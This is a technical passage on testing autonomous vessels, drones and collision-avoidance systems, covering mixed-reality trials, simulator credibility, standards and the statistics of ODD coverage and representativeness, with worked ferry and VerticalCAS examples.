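Some scenarios have no suitable environment. Testers can't drive a ferry at a kayaker in low sun to find out whether it stops in time, but they can test detection and stopping separately. They first moor the ferry and measure how close a real kayak has to come before the detector finds it. Then they run a mixed test in which a simulated kayak becomes visible to the software at that distance. This assumes that the detector works as well on a moving ferry as on a moored one, so they should also film the kayak from a moving boat at a safe distance.

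Live tests need the strictest limits because they can affect people who haven't agreed to take part. The same problem arises when tests of software agents involve live computer systems.

### A real ship among simulated traffic

Ship classification societies expect trials on board, but the trials mustn't endanger the ship or its crew. If a system behaves badly in a near-collision trial, the crew has to break off, and nobody learns whether the system would have recovered. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* (Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel, December 2025) describes how a team at the German Aerospace Center avoided this problem by putting a real vessel on a collision course with a simulated one.

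The system under test was a market-ready product that steers a ship along a planned route and avoids collisions. The researchers knew its inputs and outputs but not how it worked inside. They installed it on their test vessel, the Sally, and sent the Sally's measured position, heading, course and speed to a traffic simulator, which moved a digital copy of the vessel to match. The simulator calculated where the other, simulated ship would appear from the Sally and sent this back as radar tracks and AIS position reports, in a format the product already accepted. Each vessel could therefore react to the other.

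The simulator received the Sally's data about 0.27 seconds late. Its copy of the vessel was out of position by 34 centimetres on average and 2.4 metres at the 95th percentile. Errors of that size hardly matter when two ships pass at 100 metres, but they would spoil a docking test.

All three variants began with the ships meeting head-on, when COLREG requires both to turn clearly to starboard.

| Simulated ship | Tested system | What happened |
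|---|---|---|
| Avoids the Sally | Receives no information about the other ship | The simulated ship made one clear turn |
| Keeps to its route | Should avoid the other ship | The Sally turned away, went back towards its route too soon, then sailed a full circle |
| Avoids the Sally | Should avoid the other ship | The Sally kept returning to its route and sailed two full circles before the ships were clear |

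In the third variant, which is the most informative, the simulated ship had already turned away when the Sally returned to its route. This created a second head-on encounter and forced the simulated ship to manoeuvre again. Tests in which other vessels never react would have missed this. The researchers had to stop the second variant early because the Sally was approaching port structures, which the product had no function for avoiding.

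The trials don't show that a real vessel was necessary. This kind of indecision comes from the software's logic and might well have appeared in simulation, but Piotrowski and colleagues didn't report the same encounters in simulation alone. The product also received finished radar tracks, so the trials couldn't test whether a real radar would have picked out the other ship in heavy rain. The simulated ship always behaved as programmed, which the researchers count as an advantage because it removes human misunderstandings. It also makes runs easier to repeat. But unclear manoeuvres are dangerous partly because other crews can misread them, and a real crew might have misread the intentions of a ship turning in circles ahead.

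### Drone rescue tests in 2024

Field tests also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a forgotten setting or a missing note about the wind. Vierhauser, Meixner and Biffl wrote in *Scenario-Based Field Testing of Drone Missions* (2024) that teams usually ran drone tests in a rather improvised way. Their own tests of search-and-rescue drones took four to six people, including a mission commander, a safety inspector and pilots ready to take over by hand.

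They proposed writing each field scenario as a series of steps in a form borrowed from software development. "Given" introduces what must be true before the step, "when" the action, and "then" the result someone has to confirm. For example, given that the drone is at the test site, when the pilot places it at its launch point, then it is in position. A step can also have a responsible person, a priority and an expected duration. Some steps only collect data, such as the number of satellites the drone is receiving before take-off. Testers may carry out any step whose "given" condition holds, because wind and other conditions never repeat exactly and a fixed order would often be unworkable.

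The researchers wrote three scenarios in this form: a simple take-off (21 steps), a synchronised take-off of three drones (36 steps) and a mission (20 steps). Each took 45 to 60 minutes to write. The mission grew to 92 tasks once they included exceptions and alternatives. They then interviewed three experienced drone researchers, who confirmed that people mostly relied on spreadsheets and shared documents. The three thought the new form would help, though one warned that too many data-collection tasks could overwhelm already busy testers.

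This evaluation covered the writing of scenarios and three opinions about them. Vierhauser and colleagues didn't measure whether teams using the form made fewer mistakes in the field or lost less data. Still, the data-collection steps meet a need, because testers must know the conditions of a field run to compare it with a simulated one.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

Simulation credibility is the evidence that a simulator's results hold for the real system in a stated use. Testers gather this evidence in five steps.

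The first step is to state what the simulator will be used for. A simulator can be crude if it only has to suggest possible faults, because a false alarm wastes just an afternoon. It must be more accurate if it supports a decision to carry passengers, because false confidence may lead to deaths. For the ferry, the stated use might be to decide whether it stops at least 20 metres from a crossing kayak, from a speed of 3 metres per second.

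The next step is to validate each model separately, beginning with the vehicle's motion. Testers give the real and simulated vehicles the same commands and compare the results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small indoor vehicle in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The simulated vehicle's turning radius was 14 percent too small on right turns and 45 percent too small on left turns. They suspected that the model had been calibrated on right turns. Ferry testers should therefore try turns in both directions, at several speeds and loads.

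To check simulated sensors, WMG, University of Warwick, recommends taking the real and virtual vehicles along the same path and comparing their raw sensor outputs for both fixed and moving objects, because the system reacts to those outputs. If the system has a learned detector, testers should also run it on both sets of images, since images that look alike to a person can still produce different detections. For example, if the detector finds a real kayak at 140 metres and a simulated one at 210, the ferry has an extra 70 metres to respond in the simulator, or 23 seconds at 3 metres per second.

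Testers also need to check the models of other actors. They can use recordings of real kayakers and crews to check when the simulated ones change course. Such data don't always exist. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) points out that developers of robots for space or severe disaster areas have little real data against which to check a simulator.

In the third step, testers repeat complete scenarios physically. They should first repeat the simulated runs to see how much the results vary when nothing is changed. In *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a simulator to judge repairs to robot software, about 40 percent of verdicts could flip between repeats because of small differences in computer timing. Testers who ran such a scenario only once in simulation and once physically could easily mistake this variation for a reality gap.

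Suppose the ferry's testers draw 40 simulated scenarios at random and repeat them on the water, with a foam dummy in the kayak.

| | Passed on the water | Failed on the water |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 30 | 2 |
| Failed in simulation | 4 | 4 |

Simulation and field tests agreed in 34 of 40 scenarios, or 85 percent, but this figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from false confidence. Four of the eight scenarios that failed in simulation were false alarms, meaning they passed in the field. Two of the 32 that passed in simulation failed in the field. That is 6 percent, but with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error and separating routine scenarios from those near the pass limit. Few researchers come close to this, and only 34 of the 235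 road-vehicle studies in the survey measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

The fourth step is to measure the difference and compare it with the margin by which the system passed. If the simulated ferry takes 40 metres to stop and the real one takes 46, a simulated stop 22 metres from the kayak corresponds to a real stop 16 metres away, which is a fail. If 6 metres is the largest error the testers found, they should treat every simulated pass below 26 metres as unresolved and either repeat it physically or improve the model. More simulated runs won't help because they all contain the same error.

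Finally, testers limit their claims to the range they checked. The ferry's ODD allows wind of up to 12 m/s. If all the trials on the water took place below 8 m/s, no physical trial supports the simulated results for stronger wind. According to the 2026 survey, developers should justify any such extrapolation under guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. A change to the ferry or the simulator can also make part of the evidence obsolete. After fitting a new propeller, the developer has to repeat the stopping trials but can probably keep the camera comparison.

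### Standards for qualifying simulators

In 2023, WMG recommended creating a qualification process for simulators in land, air and marine transport. It pointed out that aviation had used simulators widely, but mainly to train pilots rather than to test automated systems. WMG proposed three levels of qualification and would regard a simulator as qualified only if it met all three:

- *Performance*: the sensor outputs and the behaviour of other actors match reality closely enough.
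- *Process*: an audit finds that the developer built the simulator properly. The auditors examine the data behind the map, look for errors in the code and calculations, and check that the developer keeps track of versions.
- *Usage*: the people who run the simulator have the necessary skills, and its documentation states what it can't do.

WMG added that every simulator has a "sweet spot" outside which its results shouldn't count as safety evidence. Its boundaries depend on the operating conditions, the use, the safety thresholds and the confidence required. Every sector could compare simulated and real outputs in much the same way, but each would need its own limits for how closely they must match.

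ISO/PAS 34506:2026, an international document on qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving, now uses the same three levels. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* announced it on 5 November 2026. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full International Standard because it requires less extensive agreement. The document supports two new United Nations rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under which manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible, but it doesn't replace the requirements of either.

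Highways News reports that the principles are also meant to apply to ships and aircraft. A shipbuilder could follow the three levels today but would have to decide, for example, how closely a simulated radar must match a real one in rain. The document isn't independent confirmation of WMG's scheme, since Siddartha Khastgir of WMG co-led the work on it with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada, which funded the underlying research.

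### Can simulation test learned perception?

Critics of simulation object that simulated images and actors differ from real ones in the ways that most affect learned systems. A person recognises a simulated kayak despite its unnaturally smooth hull, but a neural network may not if it has learned to rely on textures, reflections or sensor noise that the simulator leaves out.

The 2025 experiment with the small vehicle supports the objection. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, and the other used an ordinary clustering program to group laser measurements into obstacles. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the vehicle off its track.

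| Test | Software only | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Real vehicle, virtual objects in real sensor data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator's results for the camera system were wrong in both directions, with false alarms in every run on the difficult course and false confidence in every run in the unfamiliar room. Testers therefore couldn't have corrected the results by assuming that the simulator was always too strict or always too lenient.

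The laser system shows that the problem isn't confined to neural networks. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so its failures came from perception. With so few runs, the difference between two and four failures in eight could be chance, but the camera results are hard to explain without a difference in the images.

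Inserting virtual objects into real sensor data reproduced the real failure counts in all three tests. The method is harder to use at sea. The tests used a laboratory system that tracked the vehicle to within a millimetre, but on a rolling ship, a small error in the camera's estimated angle would make a virtual kayak appear to hover above the water.

Defenders of simulation reply that many faults don't depend on realistic sensing. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, from the French robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, summarises a study of past faults in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one of the 33 faults required a high-fidelity simulator, because it involved mechanical vibration.

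The laboratory's next study compared simulation with industrial field tests of a farm robot called Oz. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues found that a simulator with crude physics revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. It also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, and the manufacturer confirmed that problem. But the simulator could also produce failures that wouldn't occur in reality.

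Later work supports these findings. *RoboDx* (2026) cites similar ones for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, but adds that developers find simulation hard to use for testing. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing* (2025) reports that automatically generated scenarios for a four-legged inspection robot exposed failures that manual testing often missed.

This evidence answers only part of the objection. The studies of Mana and ArduPilot started from faults that developers had already found and fixed, so they don't count faults that nobody had noticed. They also examined navigation and control software rather than trained image detectors. The studies give good reason to run thousands of inexpensive simulations before a field trial, but they don't show that a detector that passes in simulation will work on the water.

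Testers can also evaluate perception separately, by measuring a detector's errors on real images and feeding errors of the same kind to the navigation software in a simulator. The simulated errors have to cluster as the real ones do, for instance in glare. This approach doesn't suit the camera system in the experiment, which has no separate detector whose output testers could replace.

Even with all these methods, a low-fidelity simulator can't expose several kinds of fault:

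- faults that depend on physics the simulator leaves out, such as Mana's vibration problem
- sensor errors that nobody has modelled, such as those caused by salt on a lens or reflections from wet paint
- delays and crashes that occur only on the real on-board computer
- bad responses to human behaviour that nobody programmed, such as a kayaker who stops to take a photograph of the ferry
- mistakes that the simulator and the system share, for instance because both use the same outdated chart

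Higher simulator fidelity helps only with effects that someone already knows about. A developer who has seen salt obscure a camera's view can add salt to the simulator and test thousands of encounters with it, but discovering the effect usually requires using a real camera at sea.

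## Measuring how well the tests represent operating conditions

Even a credible simulator provides evidence only about the conditions that testers ran in it. Testers can check those conditions for completeness, which is how much of the full set of relevant combinations of operating conditions the tests cover, and for representativeness, which is how closely the proportions of conditions in the tests match those in operation.

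A test set can have one property without the other. The table shows two ways to choose 900 scenarios for a hypothetical ferry whose failure rate depends on visibility.

| Visibility | Share of real crossings | Ferry's failure rate | Scenarios, equal split | Scenarios, drawn as in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m to 1 km | 5% | 6% | 300 | 45 |
| 1 to 5 km | 25% | 1% | 300 | 225 |
| Over 5 km | 70% | 0.2% | 300 | 630 |

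With the equal split, the ferry would fail about 2.4 percent of the scenarios, although it fails in only 0.69 percent of real crossings. Drawing scenarios as often as they occur in operation would give the right rate on average. But only 45 would have the poorest visibility, and these would produce about three failures for engineers to learn from.

The tests don't have to match the proportions in operation if testers know how often each condition occurs. To correct for an equal split, testers multiply each condition's failure rate by its share of real crossings and add the results: 0.05 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.69 percent.

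### What EASA asks for

The 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA demands both properties. Four of its objectives deal with them:

- DA-04: developers specify how complete and representative their data have to be.
- DM-07: they check the data against those requirements.
- DM-08: they confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
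- LM-16: they evaluate the trained model on all pairs of ODD parameters.

These objectives concern data sets, but they also apply to scenario tests, because every simulated encounter produces a series of states that testers can log and count.

EASA's guidance suggests that developers could assess completeness by dividing the ODD into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. For representativeness, they could use statistical tests such as the chi-squared test. EASA doesn't specify how small the boxes should be, how many points each needs or how closely the proportions must match. It expects developers to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

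Some flexibility makes sense, since a runway camera and a collision avoidance system need different boxes. But it also means two developers could both call their tests complete after doing very different amounts of work. EASA (2026) lists MLEAP, a research project on practical methods for assessing both properties, among its recent activities.

### Counting the states of a collision avoidance system

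In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) expressed completeness as a fraction that developers can calculate. Their example is VerticalCAS, a research collision avoidance system that uses neural networks and gives only vertical advice. They divided the range of each of its five variables into bins. The "intruder" in the table is the other aircraft.

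| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after fixing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations (states)** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

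They fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder always flew level in their scenarios. They also fixed the previous advice because its purpose is to keep the system from changing its advice too often, and it doesn't describe where the aircraft are.

Next, they removed states in which a collision seemed impossible or unlikely. They counted a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest approach as a near collision. If the intruder flies level, the gap can shrink no faster than the aircraft's own maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the gap can therefore fall to 100 feet only if it is currently no larger than

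h_max(τ) = 100 + 53.3 × τ feet.

With five seconds left, for example, only encounters with gaps of up to 367 feet could still become dangerous. The bound reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, when τ = 1,400 / 53.3, or about 26 seconds. With more time left, an encounter at any altitude in the ODD could still become dangerous.

Stefani and colleagues also removed diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Together, this rule and the altitude bound left 76,416 states, which equals 4,776 × 16. This indicates that the altitude bound left 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time, removing about a fifth of the states. Dropping diverging encounters then left 16 of the 32 vertical rates for each combination, removing half of the rest.

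Coverage is the fraction of required states that the tests reached. Stefani and colleagues consider the tests complete only when coverage is 1. They calculated coverage for 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations.

| | States | States reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing states | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing states | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Coverage was low because nobody had designed the earlier simulations to fill the bins. Many rows record successive moments of similar encounters, so a large number of rows doesn't guarantee high coverage. The reduction lowered coverage because it removed 4,454 of the 6,455 states reached.

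The method's most useful output is the list of the 74,415 states still missing. Testers can start a new simulated encounter in each of them and count again. At present, they would have to do this for every state on the list, although constraints shorten the list.

The percentage also depends on the size of the bins. If testers made every bin twice as wide, 192,000 states would become 24,000, and the same data would cover between 3.4 and 27 percent of them. A coverage figure means little unless testers also report the bin widths and explain why they are narrow enough. Stefani and colleagues chose altitude bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. For simplicity, they used bins of equal width throughout each range, but they recommend narrower ones where a small change matters more to safety.

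### Do the removed states matter?

Stefani and colleagues claim that their reduction from 192,000 to 76,416 states keeps every combination relevant to safety. The altitude bound removes no relevant combinations as long as the intruder flies level, because it allows for the fastest possible approach.

Removing diverging encounters is harder to justify because, although the gap is growing, bad advice from the system under test can reverse that. Suppose the aircraft is 350 feet below the intruder and descending at 600 feet per minute, with 20 seconds to the closest approach. The network wrongly advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the aircraft starts climbing five seconds later. By then the gap has grown to 400 feet. In the remaining 15 seconds, the aircraft climbs 375 feet and ends up 25 feet below the intruder.

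Tests that skip diverging encounters would miss this mistake. The two rules also rest on inconsistent assumptions. The altitude bound allows for the worst manoeuvre the aircraft could make, while the rule that removes diverging encounters assumes the aircraft will keep moving in the same direction.

Diverging states are also common after the system has intervened, because a successful avoidance manoeuvre makes the aircraft diverge. This probably explains why so many of the states reached in the earlier simulations were among those removed. In these states, the network must select whether to maintain, weaken or reverse its advice.

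Fixing the intruder's vertical rate narrows the claim further. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can close at 106.7 feet per second. An intruder 1,200 feet above or below with 15 seconds left can then become dangerous, but the 900-foot bound for a level intruder excludes it. Stefani and colleagues note that developers should add the two aircraft's maximum rates when both can change altitude.

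Whether an encounter is diverging also depends on the intruder's vertical motion. If the aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute while an intruder above it descends at 2,000, the gap shrinks by 1,500 feet per minute. A rule based only on the aircraft's own vertical rate would classify this encounter as diverging and remove it.

Even testing all 76,416 states would therefore support claims only about level-flying intruders in encounters that are not diverging. It would also miss faults that depend on the previous advice, such as switching repeatedly between "climb" and "descend". These simplifications are reasonable in a demonstration of the method, but a developer seeking approval for the full ODD would need to restore the missing variables.

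Covering pairs of values, as in combinatorial testing, would keep all five variables and require far fewer tests. The original bins form only 19,280 pairs. Covering them would take at least 6,000 tests, because there are 6,000 pairs of altitude and time and each test can cover only one. This might satisfy objective LM-16, but it would be weak evidence for VerticalCAS. Whether two aircraft are about to collide depends on altitude, both vertical rates and time, so a fault may appear only with a particular combination of all four.

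For a small network, testers could also check the advice in each of the 55 million states, which would take about nine minutes at 100,000 calculations per second. If the network was trained to reproduce a table of advice, the table can serve as the oracle. Testers would still have to simulate whole encounters to find out whether a series of individually acceptable pieces of advice keeps the aircraft apart. They can't check every possible input for a ferry's camera, because it can produce far too many different images to list.

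### Measuring differences in proportions

The same group addressed representativeness in a companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For each parameter, the developer first specifies a target distribution, the proportions the data should have. The best source is data from real operation. If none exist, the developer can use representative simulations, then physical or statistical assumptions, and finally expert knowledge.

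The next step is to compare the target with the data. Let Pᵢ be the share of cases that should fall in bin i, and Qᵢ the share that actually does. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The sum runs over all bins. D is zero when the proportions match exactly, and it rises sharply when a condition that should be common is rare in the tests. If a bin that should contain data is empty, D becomes infinite, so Stefani and colleagues assign each empty bin a share of one in a million and rescale the shares to add up to 1.

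The other measure, Cramér's V, starts from the chi-squared statistic. For n data points, with Oᵢ of them in bin i, the definitions are:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n × Pᵢ)² / (n × Pᵢ)

V = √(χ² / n) = √(Σ (Qᵢ − Pᵢ)² / Pᵢ)

V is also zero when the proportions match, but it is especially sensitive to conditions that are rare in the target and common in the tests. Comparing the equal split of the ferry scenarios with the real shares of 5, 25 and 70 percent gives D = 0.35 and V = 1.35. Most of V comes from the poorest visibility, which makes up a third of the tests but only 5 percent of real crossings.

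Stefani and colleagues propose thresholds for both measures. A divergence (D) below 0.05 is "excellent", one below 0.15 is "good", and 0.5 or more is a fail. For V, the corresponding limits are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The ferry's equal split therefore rates "poor" on D and fails on V, although including extra poor-visibility scenarios may have been sensible. These measures can show that the proportions differ, but testers have to judge whether the difference is a mistake.

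### Why the chi-squared test rejects almost everything

EASA names the chi-squared test as a possible way to check representativeness. The test rejects the hypothesis that the data follow the target distribution if χ² is larger than chance would explain. With 100 bins and the usual 5 percent significance level, the limit for χ² is about 123.

Suppose the target puts 1 percent of the data in each bin, but half the bins actually hold 1.02 percent and the other half 0.98 percent. This difference would hardly ever matter in practice. V is 0.02, and because χ² = n × V², the verdict depends on the amount of data:

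| Rows of data | χ² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | accept |
| 1,970,000 | 788 | reject |

The test checks whether there is a detectable difference, and with enough data there almost always is. Stefani and colleagues found that the test rejected every parameter, including one that matched its target almost perfectly. They therefore kept D and V, which measure the size of a difference and don't grow just because there is more data.

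The test also assumes that the rows are independent, but rows logged moments apart in the same encounter are closely related. If each encounter contributed 500 rows, 1.97 million rows would come from fewer than 4,000 encounters. Stefani and colleagues assumed independence without checking it. Testers using the chi-squared test should take one value from each encounter, such as the altitude difference when the system first gives advice.

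### The altitude result

The companion study used data from VerticalCAS and from a related system that advises pilots to turn. The table shows some of the study's results, with V as Stefani and colleagues reported it.

| Parameter | Bins filled | D | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
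| Time to closest approach, vertical system | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Distance to intruder | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
| Direction to intruder | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |

Testers need to check how the data is distributed across bins as well as how many bins it fills. For relative altitude, the data filled almost 90 percent of the bins, but its divergence from the target distribution was about twice the failing threshold. Most recorded altitudes were within 500 feet of the intruder's, while the target was a broad bell curve spanning ±2,800 feet.

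The two measures appear to disagree about altitude, which fails on D but is rated "good" on V. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to empty bins, which inflate D. But in their chart, the largest contributions to D come from altitudes a few hundred to about 2,000 feet from the centre, where most bins contained data.

More likely, the reported V doesn't follow the paper's formula. The formula gives χ² = n × V², so the reported V of 0.0013 for time to closest approach implies a χ² of only about 3. That parameter would easily have passed the chi-squared test, yet Stefani and colleagues report that it was rejected. Elsewhere they describe V as also adjusted for the degrees of freedom, which are 99 for 100 bins. If they divided χ² by 99 as well as by n, the reported values are about a tenth of what the formula would give.

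With this correction, V for altitude would be about 1.67, a clear fail. The two measures would then agree on altitude but not on distance to the intruder, for which V would rise to 0.21 ("moderate") while D would remain "excellent".

The remaining disagreement comes from the thresholds. For small differences, D is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.4, which is a fail, corresponds to a D of about 0.08, which is "good". Stefani and colleagues present the thresholds as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits, and developers would need to align the two scales before relying on both.

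The choice of target matters even more. Stefani and colleagues used expert judgement to choose the bell curve for altitude, and they acknowledge that real dangerous encounters cluster at small altitude differences. A narrower target might have turned the fail into a pass without any new tests. The range was also a choice, since the completeness study limited the same variable to ±1,500 feet.

A developer could therefore pass by choosing a target that resembles the existing data. EASA warns against such after-the-fact justification and advises developers to decide first what the chosen technique must achieve. Aviation developers could take the target from an airspace encounter model, and ferry operators could take it from weather records and counts of passing boats.

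Some passes also provide little information. The time to closest approach, for example, matched its target because it counts down steadily in every encounter and the simulator logged it at regular intervals. This produces a nearly even distribution whether or not the encounters resemble real traffic.

Stefani and colleagues check one parameter at a time, so their method can also fail to detect when the tests leave out a combination of conditions. Suppose a ferry meets strong wind on 20 percent of crossings, poor visibility on 20 percent, and both together on 10 percent. A test set could include strong wind in 20 percent of scenarios and poor visibility in another 20 percent, but never both together. Each parameter would match its target, but the tests would miss a combination that occurs on 10 percent of crossings.

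Developers also have to reconcile representativeness with coverage of the required combinations. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking representativeness first, because correcting the proportions requires new data, which change the combinations covered. But filling in missing combinations afterwards changes the proportions. It is simpler to keep two test sets, one drawn in operational proportions to estimate failure rates and another designed to cover every required combination.

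### Other ways to measure coverage

Terminology varies between fields, so comparing test reports requires checking how each one defines its terms. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses "completeness" for how fully a single scenario is described, "coverage" for the breadth of a scenario set, and "exposure" for the likelihood of meeting a scenario in operation.

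One review classifies coverage measures by whether they give a percentage and whether that percentage can reach 100. A distance travelled has no maximum, so it can't show how much testing remains. Some percentages approach 100 only with infinite data. In 2015, Rob Alexander and colleagues argued for "situation coverage", which avoids both problems by counting how many situations from a finite list the tests have reached.

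For a ferry, testers might combine five types of encounter with three bands of visibility and two of light level, giving 30 situations. If the tests cover 27 of them, situation coverage is 90 percent. The measure is easy to understand and shows which three situations the tests missed, but it depends on the list, so tests without a swimmer can still reach 100 percent if the list doesn't include swimmers.

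The main alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | The share of the ODD inside the outline around all tested points | Ignores gaps inside the outline |
| Spheres around tests | The share of the ODD within a set distance of a tested point | Depends on the chosen distance and can exceed 100% |
| Density estimate | How closely the tests are packed in each part of the ODD | Someone must decide what density is enough |
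| Separate parameter coverage | The share of each parameter's range that the tests reached | Ignores combinations |
| Saturation | Whether new recordings still reveal new kinds of behaviour | Can level off before rare behaviour appears |

A convex hull can contain large untested regions. If a ferry's ODD has only wind and current, four tests that combine their minimum and maximum values give 100 percent coverage, even though no test used a moderate wind. Stefani and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, who found density estimates more promising because they handle more parameters and can locate thinly tested regions.

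Saturation can help testers decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose a harbour's traffic records contain 40 kinds of encounter after 1,000 hours, 46 after 2,000 and 47 after 3,000. Another 1,000 hours will probably add few common kinds. But a kind that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours has a 74 percent chance of being absent from all 3,000 hours, so the slowdown in new kinds provides little evidence about rare dangers.

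### What coverage can't show

A bin counts as covered once a test reaches it, whether or not the system passes. If VerticalCAS gave dangerous advice in all 76,416 states, its coverage would still be 100 percent. Test reports should therefore give the number of failures in each region alongside its coverage.

Even a passed test provides little evidence about the rest of its bin. Testers need 29 random tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails in less than a tenth of the situations within a bin. Doing this for all 76,416 bins would take about 2.2 million tests. Testers can instead repeat tests only in the bins where a mistake would be most dangerous.

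A test can also reach a bin without revealing a fault there. Stefani and colleagues refer to a model by the software researcher Jeffrey Voas, in which a test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault changes the program's state, and that change affects the output. During a test, a ferry's detector might lose a distant kayak for two seconds without changing the ferry's course. The test would cover the bin and pass, but the same error could cause a collision at closer range. Testers could plant known faults in a copy of the software, as they can when checking a search, to measure how often tests that cover a fault's bin detect the fault.

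Tests that cover the ODD may also fail to cover a neural network's internal representation, the patterns of numbers into which it converts its input. Two images from the same bin may produce very different patterns, and images that people consider different may produce nearly identical ones. This mismatch is why Ryan and McDermid object that human categories don't show where a learned model works.

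Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead. Neuron coverage, one of the measures in the review by de Gelder and colleagues, is the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. It can reveal parts of the network that no test has used. However, the output depends on how neurons act together, so tests can activate every neuron and still leave most combinations untested.

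Images are difficult for every method based on a list of parameters because, as EASA observes, nobody can codify every possible background. As one alternative, EASA describes a discriminator, a program that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended distribution. Testers check it with data whose origin they know. For the ferry, it should accept new images from the intended harbour and reject images from a different one. It could then flag an unfamiliar background even if the ODD has no row for it, but it wouldn't show whether the ferry's detector can find a kayak in front of that background.

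## Turning test results into a claim about safety

Testers rarely choose conditions in the proportions that occur in real operation, so a test suite's pass rate doesn't measure safety in use. To make a claim about safety, they have to correct for this difference, allow for situations they never tested, and explain why others should trust the evidence.

### Weighting each class by how often it occurs

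The weighting that corrected the equal split of visibility works for any set of classes. Suppose every encounter belongs to exactly one of k classes. Let wᵢ be the share of real encounters in class i, and pᵢ the probability that the ferry fails in an encounter of that class. The probability that it fails in a real encounter is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_k p_k

A suite's overall failure rate has the same form, but each wᵢ is the share of tests in class i. The two rates agree if these shares match those in operation, or if the ferry fails equally often in every class.

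The table gives an invented example in which testers ran 1,000 random scenarios from each of three classes.

| Class | Share of real encounters | Failures in 1,000 tests | Contribution to failure rate in use | Upper limit of contribution, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vessels, good visibility | 70% | 0 | 0% | 0.21% |
| Sailing boats and kayaks, good visibility | 25% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.16% |
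| Any craft, poor visibility | 5% | 30 | 0.15% | 0.20% |

The ferry failed 32 of 3,000 tests, or 1.07 percent, but the weighted estimate is only 0.2 percent of real encounters.

The class with no failures contributes the most uncertainty. By the rule of three, 1,000 passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. At a weight of 70 percent, this class could add 0.21 percentage points to the overall estimate and double it. The usual standard error formula leaves out this uncertainty because it assigns zero uncertainty to a class without failures.

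To get a limit for the total that holds with at least 95 percent confidence, testers can set each of the three limits at 98.3 percent confidence and add them. The sum is 0.7 percent. Adding up the last column doesn't give a 95 percent limit, because those three limits all hold together with only about 86 percent confidence. Another 3,000 passes in the most common class would bring the 0.7 percent limit below 0.5 percent. Engineers looking for defects would do better to use those runs to test poor visibility, where the ferry fails most.

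Testers also need evidence for the weights. If poor visibility accounted for 10 percent of encounters and the most common class for 65 percent, the estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.35 percent. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts must explain why the places where they recorded traffic represent the intended operating area. Testers must also sample scenarios within each class in proportion to how often they occur in use, because a thousand easy motor-vessel encounters would make that class look safer than it is.

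An accident rate depends not only on the failure rate per encounter but also on how often encounters occur and how often a failure leads to a collision. With four encounters an hour, a failure rate of 0.2 percent means one failed encounter in 125 hours. If one failure in 500 leads to a collision, that is one collision in 62,500 hours. The 1-in-500 figure needs its own evidence, because many test failures are only breaches of a distance limit.

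### Correcting for a biased search

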